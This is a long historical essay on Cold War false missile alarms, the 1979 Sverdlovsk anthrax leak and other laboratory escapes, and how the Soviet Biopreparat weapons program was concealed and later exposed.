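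The duty officers had good reason to doubt the warning. The sensors had found nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States come close to nuclear war. Podvig argues that the alarm still lasted half an hour because officers had checklists for a possible attack but none for a display they didn't trust. The senators are right that SAC's steps were reversible and that more senior people would have had to order an attack. But Podvig has found a real weakness, since officers following procedure kept raising the alert after they had stopped believing in the threat.

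The false warning recurred three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. A software change that should have caught the error did not. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft a second time and stood down 13 minutes after the other command posts had ended their conference.

Engineers then removed the missile numbers from the filler message and gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. These repairs were sensible, but the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that blaming a cheap chip hid deeper faults in the system's design. He also thinks officers might have reacted more strongly during a crisis or Soviet missile tests.

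In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but make the repairs "with a minimum of publicity". Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident* (1980), sent Carter the summary prepared for Congress and noted that it could also serve as a press release "if the incident leaks". Congress therefore learned of the alarm quickly, and Hart and Goldwater published their findings in October. A smaller alarm on May 28, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, stayed out of the public record until 2012.

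On January 2, 2025, a US government appeals panel declassified the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alerts* (June 14, 1980), but the passage on what military commands should do after a missile warning remains blacked out.

### Stanislav Petrov and the satellite alarm of 1983

There is no comparable set of Soviet documents, so accounts of the best-known Soviet alarm rely heavily on the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) recounts that he was the lieutenant colonel in charge of a warning bunker south of Moscow just after midnight on September 26, 1983. The computer reported a few American missiles, usually given as five. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the satellites to give a false warning. The Soviet Union had put the satellite system into service in late 1982, before it was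 fully ready, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018).

The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) repeats the popular version, in which Petrov broke his instructions by not reporting the launches. In other accounts, he called his commanders and told them the alarm was false. The second version makes more sense, because the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically. Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve hundreds of missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today notes.

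How close this came to war is disputed. Chatham House, the London research institute, argues that it "could very easily have resulted in retaliation", because both arsenals were on high alert and US-Soviet relations were terrible. But Petrov had no power to launch anything, and at least three levels of command stood between the satellite operators and a decision. Soviet leaders also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating. If everyone had believed the alarm, the likely result would have been a preliminary order readying the forces to respond.

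This makes an immediate launch unlikely, assuming Soviet commanders followed procedure. The American duty officer in October 1979 departed from procedure by being more cautious, and a frightened Soviet commander might have departed from it by being less cautious. Petrov removed that risk, but nobody knows how large it was. The public record of that autumn has since shrunk slightly. An official US history that reappeared in January 2025 was missing 15 pages on Able Archer 83, a NATO nuclear exercise in November 1983 that had worried Soviet leaders, according to Reader Supported News' *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*.

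### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. An attacker might fire a single Trident first, because a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere could blind Russian radars before the main attack.

The false alarm occurred because Norway's advance notice of the launch never reached the radar crews. According to one Russian account, the notice gave the place but not an exact time, which depended on the weather. The radars correctly tracked a real rocket, unlike the satellites that reported nonexistent missiles in 1983.

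Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents conflicting accounts. President Boris Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's flight with his generals. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and rates the danger at three out of ten.

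The evidence that Russia nearly fired is poor. Yeltsin was the obvious witness, but he had reason to exaggerate because the war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak. The forces that ran the warning system also wanted to show their value while a rival service was trying to take over part of it. Podvig relies on knowledge of the system and on private conversations, which outsiders cannot check. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2005) notes. Even Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat who believes the alarm did reach the briefcase, reported that officers assessed it within minutes and that it apparently never reached the launch crews.

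### India's accidental launch of 2022

On March 9, 2022, India fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan by mistake. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion the next day. India acknowledged it only on March 11, when its defense ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an inquiry.

India changed its explanation in August. Its inquiry found that three officers had not followed standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them. Pakistan rejected this as inadequate. It had asked for a joint investigation from the start and complained that India had not warned it immediately. India may well have blamed the right people, but it investigated itself and published very little, so outsiders cannot tell why three officers were able to launch a missile by accident.

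Indian safeguards did not stop this launch. The missile carried no warhead, which limited the damage, and Pakistan's restraint prevented a military exchange. The National Security Archive cites the episode as evidence that such an accident could start a wider conflict. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and a missile can cross their shared border within minutes, so Pakistan might have less time to judge the next missile.

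### Human judgment and AI

In the American alarms, officers caught the computer's mistakes by checking them against independent sensor data that engineers had provided. People often cite these alarms as proof that a human in the loop will catch such mistakes, but they show this only for officers who had that kind of data. Petrov had less data to check against and relied more on his own judgment.

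Podvig thinks this matters for AI. The false numbers of 1980 were crude, yet officers gave them a lot of weight. If the display had shown a polished assessment from an AI system, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because the staff there might not have known how the system reached its conclusion. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could honor that agreement and still order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system.

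## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979 and other escapes from state laboratories

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of what looked like pneumonia. The American duty officers of 1979 and 1980 could check a false warning against other sensors within minutes, but doctors in Sverdlovsk had no similar way to check the cause of the deaths. The people most likely to know the cause worked inside a closed military compound, and the Soviet Union had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention for four years.

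In 1979, Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, had 1.2 million people. It lies about 1,400 kilometers east of Moscow. The disease was anthrax, which mainly affects grazing animals. Its bacteria form tough spores that can survive in soil for decades. People usually catch it through the skin, from handling sick animals, and more rarely by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. The inhaled form is the deadliest, but it doesn't pass easily between people, so the outbreak stayed local.

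### From a missing filter to the first deaths

The facility's existence is the best-established part of the story. Compound 19 was a military microbiology center in the south of the city, and in 1987 the Soviet government declared a military disease laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Meselson (1988) reported in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that, according to the declaration, the laboratory had no pathogens.

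Historians have only testimony about what went wrong inside the laboratory. In a 1992 documentary, a retired counterintelligence officer who had worked in the city said that tapped telephone calls from the laboratory had revealed that a technician forgot to replace a safety filter, according to NWA Online's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons program, told a similar story, but he had overheard it from colleagues, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*. Other accounts differ: according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter and the machines ran for several hours without it, while *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the leak to a miscommunication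 about a filter taken out for cleaning. Russia has never published a maintenance log or an inquiry report. A missing filter is the most likely explanation, but all these accounts may come from the same few people.

Weather records and evidence of where the victims had been strongly suggest that a cloud of spores drifted south on Monday, April 2. This evidence took 15 years to assemble.

The evidence for what happened in the hospitals comes from interviews and surviving papers. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, found that the first recorded patient fell ill on April 4 and that bacteriologists confirmed anthrax on April 11. From the next day, the city sent most suspected cases to Hospital No. 40. Medical teams visited patients' homes, disinfected kitchens and gave antibiotics to the households. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees,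 and police shot stray dogs. In mid-April, clinics began offering a vaccine to 59,000 people in the worst-hit district, and about 80 percent took at least one dose.

### The tainted-meat story

City posters and newspapers blamed meat from sick animals. Viktor Romanenko, a public health researcher in Sverdlovsk, remembered that he and his colleagues could tell from the timing and pattern of cases that the source was airborne. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he said of the official explanation. They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and agents of the KGB, the Soviet security service, took the medical records from his office.

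According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), rumors of a germ accident reached a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany in October 1979. When the US embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten infected meat sold in breach of veterinary rules. Soviet journals then published an epidemiological article and an account of two people being prosecuted for selling such meat.

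By 1988 the story had become detailed. Soviet physicians toured the United States and told audiences of more than 200 specialists that the source was a 29-ton batch of bone meal, a cattle feed supplement, from a plant southeast of the city. Workers there had supposedly taken no pressure readings during sterilization, kept no record of how long it lasted, and moved raw and sterilized material in the same wheelbarrows. The physicians also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines.

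Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969, had arranged the visit. The CIA had asked him to study the Sverdlovsk evidence in 1980, and he doubted the agency's conclusion that there had been a leak. In a 1988 report, he called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg had gone further in a 1986 memo, calling the account "very likely to be true".

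People who blamed tainted meat rather than a leak had some good reasons. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and in 1927 an outbreak in another Soviet city, apparently from sausage, had killed 27 people. New patients had kept appearing in Sverdlovsk for six weeks, although textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of a few days. That seemed to fit meat stored in refrigerators better than a cloud that had passed in an afternoon. An American physicist who lived in the city during the outbreak had noticed nothing unusual. *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* (Wade, 1994) recounts that the agencies that suspected a leak had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which turned out to be bee excrement.

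In an interview for Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson said he should have made clear that the 1988 article reported Soviet claims and not necessarily his own beliefs. This is only partly convincing, because although he labeled the long summary as the physicians' account, he himself judged it plausible and called on Washington to review its version. He had also asked repeatedly to visit the city, and few of his critics could have arranged a visit either.

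Soviet officials were still protecting their story about the accident a decade later. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal memos from the winter of 1989–90. In early January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and sharing some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident, and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all the earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The ministry withdrew the wording the next day.

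The admission came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, privately told President George H. W. Bush that the American accusation was right. In May he told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted "our military development was the cause". Yeltsin presented himself as another victim of the deception, but NWA Online counts him as part of it because he was the region's top official in 1979, as Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk.

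It is also unclear who lied first. Meselson suspects that the meat story started with officers at Compound 19, who would not have wanted to tell Moscow that they had killed dozens of people and exposed a secret site. If so, the leadership may have believed the story for a while before choosing to defend it.

### How a map of the victims exposed the source

In June 1992 Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk, with a team that included his wife, Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist. The hospital records were gone, but a member of parliament gave them a list of 68 dead, with addresses, which the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. Guillemin led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team checked the names against gravestones and against notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies.

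The team mainly wanted to know where people had been during the day in the first week of April. They had both a home address and a workplace for 66 patients, some of them survivors. When they mapped where each patient had probably spent the day, 57 were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked outside the strip but lived in it, so the team mapped them at home instead. This made the pattern look slightly stronger, but it was already strong without them. Of the remaining six, three had jobs, such as driving a truck, that could have taken them through the area.

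Five army reservists helped to establish the date of the release. They lived and worked outside the strip, but had attended daytime classes at a base next to Compound 19. The classes began on April 2, and the men went home each evening. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of April 2. It blew in that direction in fewer than 2 percent of readings for the rest of the month.

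The last piece of evidence was that sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometers from the compound. The first confirmed losses were on April 5. Bad meat or feed could have made people and sheep ill in the same month, but it would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

Three other studies dealt with questions that the map left open:

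- *How the victims caught it.* Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had performed autopsies during the outbreak. With colleagues, they published *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993). All 42 bodies had the bleeding and dead tissue in the chest that inhaled anthrax causes. The study also explains the photographs of 1988: 39 of the victims had bleeding spots in the gut, but the infection had reached it through the blood. The pictures were real, and the Soviet physicians' explanation of them was wrong.
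- *Why people fell ill for six weeks.* In 2006 Dean Wilkening, a physicist at CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, compared the outbreak with animal experiments. The animals had received large doses and fallen ill within one to five days, while people in Sverdlovsk had apparently inhaled very few spores and took about ten days. Wilkening showed that both figures could be right, because spores take longer to start growing when there are fewer of them. This answers the objection that one cloud could not cause illness weeks after the wind had changed.
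- *Whether the bacteria were engineered.* Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed the strain's DNA from preserved tissue of two victims. It resembled natural Russian strains, with no sign of genetic manipulation. The suspicion of a modified germ had lasted 37 years, as Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out. The tissue also showed no mixture of strains. A Russian general had argued in 1998 that four different strains ruled out a military release, though samples from two victims can't settle that for all of them.

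### How many died and how much escaped

Sources give different death tolls, mainly because the KGB took the records. Soviet physicians reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and colleagues started with the 68 names on the compensation list, removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They could confirm only 11 survivors. *The sepsis model* cites an estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths, and early émigré reports gave a figure of a thousand deaths.

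A death toll of a thousand is hard to believe, because the team found 66 grave markers in the part of the cemetery reserved for anthrax victims, and nearly all the names on them matched the list. The number of survivors is much less certain, because there are no graves or autopsy notes to count them by, and doctors may have missed mild cases.

The amount of anthrax that escaped is still disputed. The amount matters because the Biological Weapons Convention permits research on defenses such as vaccines, and officials at Compound 19 said in the early 1990s they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram. A 1986 US intelligence report had put it as high as 10 kilograms, and William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figure.

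A small leak would not prove that the operation was small or peaceful, because a large plant can also have a small leak. Wade asked why Moscow would invent such an elaborate story to hide an accident in lawful research. Yeltsin accepted the charge that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Alibek described industrial production at the site. Nobody outside Russia has seen the compound's records, but the evidence clearly favors a weapons program.

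### What concealment cost

Antibiotics work well against inhaled anthrax if people start them before they feel ill, and poorly afterward. In Wilkening's best model, treatment by the third day saves 90 percent of those exposed. In Sverdlovsk, the third day was April 5, six days before anyone confirmed anthrax.

There was still time to help many people after that. In the case table that Meselson and colleagues published, at least 27 of the 66 dead first fell ill on April 12 or later. Health teams were working hard by then, but they were looking for contaminated meat, and they gave antibiotics to patients' families, who had not necessarily been near the cloud. With an honest account from the compound, they could have gone straight to the ceramics factory in the strip, where 18 of the known patients worked, and to the roughly 7,000 people who lived nearby. They would also have known to look for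 the reservists, two of whom fell ill on April 25 and 27, more than three weeks after their classes began, and died.

No one can say how many of the 27 would have survived with early treatment. People would have had to keep taking the drugs for weeks, and it is unclear how soon the compound's staff noticed the leak. But very probably some of the people who died would have lived if the leak had not been kept secret.

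The lie also damaged relations with the United States, which argued with the Soviet Union about Sverdlovsk throughout the 1980s but never lodged the formal complaint that the convention allowed. In Russia, the denials continued after Yeltsin's admission. The general who raised the four strains also claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19. Wampler and Blanton found in 2001 that the survivors had apparently never received the higher pensions Yeltsin had promised.

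Since Sverdlovsk, few outsiders have believed a bare denial from Moscow. Daria Shipilova, a young worker at a plague research institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, died in the fall of 2026. The authorities blamed pneumonia of unknown origin and denied any laboratory accident. They may be telling the truth, but *Russia's plague lab mystery* (Young, 2026) notes that more than three weeks later they had still not named the cause or explained why about 200 of her contacts had reportedly gone into quarantine or under observation.

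### Aralsk, Pirbright and Dugway

Eight years before Sverdlovsk, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people caught it, and three, all unvaccinated, died. The first patient was a young fisheries scientist who had just returned from a research voyage. Soviet health workers sealed off the town and vaccinated tens of thousands of people within weeks, which probably prevented a much larger epidemic. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, even though it was a leading supporter of the campaign to eradicate the disease. The official Soviet report became public only in 2002.

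There is a serious possibility that a weapons test on Vozrozhdeniya, an island in the Aral Sea, infected the scientist as the ship passed. The National Interest presents this as fact, but the surviving evidence doesn't prove it. The Soviet investigators of 1971 thought she had caught smallpox on shore during the voyage, and the disease was still circulating in Afghanistan. The American physician Alan Zelicoff disputed their account, partly because she remembered staying aboard. The best witness for a test is Pyotr Burgasov, who said in 2001 that smallpox released on the island had reached the ship. Burgasov had shown he was willing to deceive when, as deputy health minister, he presented the meat story to Meselson, but in this case he was admitting something that embarrassed his own side.

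In August 2007, cattle near the British village of Pirbright, in Surrey, caught foot-and-mouth disease, which devastates livestock but is almost harmless to people. The virus was a 1960s strain that survived only in laboratories. A government-funded institute and a private vaccine company, Merial, both used it on a shared site a few kilometers from the farm. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains during heavy rain, and that construction trucks had then carried contaminated mud past the farm. They could not prove whether the institute or Merial had released the virus, though Merial worked with far larger volumes. People at the site had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay for it.

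The disease reached eight farms, and the authorities killed well over a thousand animals. The day after confirming the first case, the government announced the strain and named Pirbright as the suspected source. Pirbright's own scientists had identified the virus, because the institute was also the national reference laboratory. The investigators published their full findings within five weeks.

In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had supplied as dead. Dugway used radiation to kill the spores and then tested part of each batch for survivors. A Pentagon review found both steps unreliable, and about half of the batches still in Dugway's stores contained live spores. The shipments had gone on for more than ten years, and nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad had received samples, either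 directly or second-hand. About thirty people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

| Case | Likely cause | Harm | First reliable public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aralsk, 1971 | Disputed: a weapons test or natural infection | 3 deaths | About 30 years later |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Missing air filter, according to testimony | At least 66 deaths | 13 years later |
| Pirbright, 2007 | Leaking drains | Eight infected farms | A day after the first confirmed case |
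| Dugway, found in 2015 | Unreliable sterilization and testing | No illness | Days after discovery, but over ten years after the first bad shipments |

Apart from Aralsk, where the cause is uncertain, these were failures of maintenance or routine procedure, which can happen under any government. Such failures are common in laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, 69 percent of which were due to staff errors in following procedures. The Soviet cases stand out for the deaths and the decades of lying. The long delay at Dugway was different because its staff apparently believed their own tests. An outside customer with no reason to keep quiet discovered the mistake. Romanenko and the other doctors in Sverdlovsk understood their outbreak much sooner, but could not publish what they knew.

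The comparison is still a little unfair to the Soviet Union. Pirbright and Dugway were doing lawful work, so admitting an accident did not mean admitting to a banned weapons program. An accident at Dugway in 1968 is a closer match, because the United States was still developing chemical and biological weapons. A cloud of nerve gas drifted off the test range, and 6,000 sheep died. The Army at first denied responsibility, much as Soviet officers later did. But a US senator released details of the test within days, and the public anger helped prompt the review that led Nixon to renounce biological weapons in 1969.

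## Biopreparat: how a banned weapons program stayed hidden

At about the time Nixon gave up biological weapons, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger program of their own. Its central agency, Biopreparat, looked like part of the pharmaceutical industry and did make medicines, but its main job was to develop biological weapons and prepare to mass-produce them. It did this for nearly twenty years, in breach of a treaty that Soviet diplomats had helped write. The military compound in Sverdlovsk that leaked anthrax in 1979 belonged to the Ministry of Defense, which ran the openly military side of the same program.

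### Why Moscow wanted it

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stagnated, and some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives two men most of the credit for reviving it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with Western genetic engineering. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said party leaders would never pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg considered him the most influential advocate. The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing program and probably argued that the United States had only pretended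 to end its own program and had moved the work to universities and companies.

This was false, but a Soviet official without access to raw intelligence would have struggled to disprove it. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money. In the late 1960s, the United States also ran a disinformation campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The campaign may have strengthened Soviet suspicions, but the available Politburo papers don't mention it, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons to want the Soviet program.

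Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and the first secret order in 1971. The Soviet government therefore already planned to break the treaty when it signed in April 1972. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, disliked military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defense, so the people who wanted the weapons also judged whether the country needed them.

### Counting the staff

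Nobody has a firm figure for Biopreparat's size. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington, 2022) puts its staff at more than 30,000 at its height. An older press account, *Planning a Plague*, gives 25,000 people at 18 or more research sites, plus six mothballed factories and a storage complex in Siberia. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

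Part of the difference comes from what people count. Rimmington includes design centers, pilot plants and factories that could switch between civilian and military production. The factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was ready to make tons of anthrax if Moscow gave the order. It is debatable whether workers at such a plant were making weapons in a year when no order came.

Secrecy also makes it harder to count the program's weapons workers. Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, had 4,200 employees, but only about 30 were cleared to know that its purpose was to develop offensive weapons. The count for Vector could be in the thousands or about 30, depending on whether it includes employees who didn't know that purpose.

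### Three stories for three audiences

Biopreparat's best protection was that much of its equipment also had civilian uses. The same kinds of tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Roughly 15 percent of a typical institute's work was civilian, so local people and visitors could see real civilian work being done. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and party documents called biological weapons "special problems".

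The program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. Few people on the military's General Staff knew about it. American researchers interviewed former Soviet strategists at length between 1990 and 1993, and Zilinskas found that the word "biological" never appeared in the two volumes of results.

Inside an institute, what an employee heard depended on their clearance:

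- *The open legend.* Local people and most junior staff heard that the institute did civilian research.
- *The closed legend.* Staff who could see that some of the work was military heard that it was defensive, such as making vaccines for soldiers.
- *The truth.* Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the institute was developing weapons for attack.

An employee who saw through the first cover story would find a second one, about defensive research, that sounded like the real secret. The treaty allows defensive research, so the second story would also have been fairly harmless if it had leaked.

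It is hard to tell how many people believed the cover story. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the treaty, and *Pravda*, the party newspaper, had reported that the treaty was in force without printing the article that contains the ban. But the scientists also had an obvious reason to claim ignorance. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought that only someone very naive could have failed to realize what the work was for. The KGB also justified the work to staff at compulsory briefings by saying that the United States had an offensive program and the Soviet Union had to match it.

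Foreign governments had no right to inspect the facilities. An early British draft of the treaty had provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision. For years afterward, US intelligence agencies believed the Soviet Union was cheating but could not prove it publicly.

### Deaths inside the program

The secrecy also covered accidents, some of them long before Biopreparat. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute outside Moscow, caught plague during a vaccine experiment. He traveled to Moscow before he had symptoms and infected two other people. All three died. Health officials contained the outbreak, and the Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometers away. Zilinskas's account suggests that Soviet leaders took the danger to Moscow seriously but did not intend to give up the work.

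In April 1988 Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at Vector, pricked himself while injecting a guinea pig with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. He died about two weeks later. Alibek and Handelman recount that his colleagues kept virus taken from his body, named the strain after him and went on developing it as a weapon. People outside the program learned of his death about ten years later, mainly from Alibek. A hospital laboratory could have had the same accident, but it would have had less reason to hide the death and no reason to turn the virus into a weapon.

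### Pasechnik's defection and the denials of 1990

The concealment began to fail in late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and he described a huge program that included genetically engineered germs. Britain shared the information with the United States, but neither government made it public. President Bush did not mention the program when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta that December. Britain and the United States wanted to settle the matter quietly, partly because Gorbachev was cooperating on other weapons and they didn't want to weaken him at home. The public first heard Pasechnik's story in 1994, as Zilinskas notes in an article on the Soviet plague laboratories.

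The Kremlin papers that Hoffman published show how Soviet leaders responded in 1990:

- *May 14.* The British and American ambassadors in Moscow deliver a formal protest about a large secret program.
- *May 15.* Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sends Gorbachev a memo on the program's history, at Gorbachev's request.
- *May 17.* US Secretary of State James Baker raises the matter with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze in the back of a limousine. By Baker's account, Shevardnadze doubts that it could be true but promises to check.
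- *June 2.* Bush and Gorbachev discuss it privately at Camp David.
- *August 1.* Shevardnadze's talking points for Baker, which officials have drafted in Zaikov's office, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Shevardnadze later alluded to this episode in his memoirs, adding that "lying is always unproductive". Alibek recalled that when he took Biopreparat's proposed reply to the May protest to a deputy foreign minister, the official said he knew none of it was true.

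It is unclear how much Gorbachev knew before May 1990. The Politburo was discussing the program by November 1986, because negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, but the military and Biopreparat then obtained repeated extensions, and advanced research continued throughout. Zaikov's memo was selective, and Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to each other and to Gorbachev as well as to the world, so Gorbachev may not have known the full extent of the program in early 1990. After May 15, though, he knew enough to recognize the August denial as false.

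Gorbachev had political reasons to leave the program alone. He was losing control of the country, and by late 1990 he depended on the army and the KGB, which also controlled much of the information he received. Admitting the program existed would have shown that years of Soviet denials were false, as his defense minister had pointed out in January 1990. Western governments raised the issue quietly, which probably made it easier for Moscow to keep lying, since a false answer in private carried little risk.

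### The visits, Alibek and the failed agreement of 1992

After long negotiations, British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek helped host them. According to his memoir, Biopreparat removed incriminating equipment, coached staff on what to say and planned long meals and speeches to use up the visitors' time. At one institute, the hosts said the light in a test chamber was broken. When Christopher Davis, a British intelligence analyst, took out a flashlight, they tried to stop him from using it. The experts left more suspicious, but the Soviet government still admitted nothing.

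Alibek was among the Soviet experts who made a return visit to the United States that December. He wrote that he had believed the KGB's briefings, but the old American weapons sites he saw had plainly been out of use for years. Back home, his superiors still wanted a report that the Americans had a weapons program. He left Biopreparat and defected in 1992.

By then Yeltsin had admitted the violation and, in April 1992, ordered the program to end. But Russia's official declaration to the other treaty members that year was badly incomplete. In September, after another scientist from Pasechnik's old institute had defected, the United States and Britain persuaded Russia to sign a trilateral statement. In it, Russia conceded that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and that some of the work had continued until March 1992. It also promised to allow visits, eventually including visits to the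 military laboratories.

Western experts visited civilian sites over the next two years, and what they saw confirmed their suspicions, but they never got into the military sites. The agreement gave Russia reciprocal rights, which its negotiators used to stall. They insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before any military visit, and demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas. Reciprocity was a reasonable principle, and American and British companies would have had real secrets to protect. But the Russian demands kept growing, and in 1996 Yeltsin told President Clinton to stop raising the subject.

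Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the generals responsible, but never did. Some American diplomats thought he wanted to end the program but could not control his officials. Others came to doubt that he had ever been serious. Three military institutes, in Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), have never opened to foreign inspectors.

### How far to trust Alibek

Much of what the public knows about Biopreparat comes from Alibek, who had firsthand knowledge of its factories, research and managers. But Zilinskas points out that even senior staff were not cleared to know about decisions at the top or how the military meant to use the weapons. Alibek also worked in the American biodefense industry after he defected, which gave him a financial interest in people taking the threat seriously.

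Some of Alibek's more alarming claims don't hold up well. In *Biohazard*, he described plans to put germs on SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that work on such a weapon had begun in the 1970s but stalled, and that he had apparently not mentioned it when intelligence officers first questioned him. They also concluded that the stockpiles contained no genetically engineered germs. Scientists had developed and tested some by 1990, but the program ended before anyone mass-produced them.

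Their history is the better source because they interviewed many people and could compare the answers. It still depends more on interviews than on declassified records, and many of the witnesses worked for Biopreparat and had the same gaps in their knowledge as Alibek. Rimmington, whose book concentrates on Biopreparat, agrees that this was the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program in history.

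Russia confirmed the basic charge against the Soviet Union in the trilateral statement, and the Kremlin's own papers show officials discussing how to hide the program, so the charge doesn't depend on any of these authors. The military's intentions are much less certain. Even Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not find out which countries the Soviet Union expected to attack with these weapons, or in what kind of war.

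### Russia today

Under Vladimir Putin, senior officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive. The State Department (2025) judged in its April compliance report that Russia has an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the treaty. It had reached a similar conclusion before, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported. The public report includes little of the intelligence behind this judgment. Zilinskas thought that parts of the old program had survived and could become the basis of a new one, but he presented a new program only as a possibility. Russia's history and its closed laboratories are good reasons for suspicion, but they don't prove that it has an offensive program.

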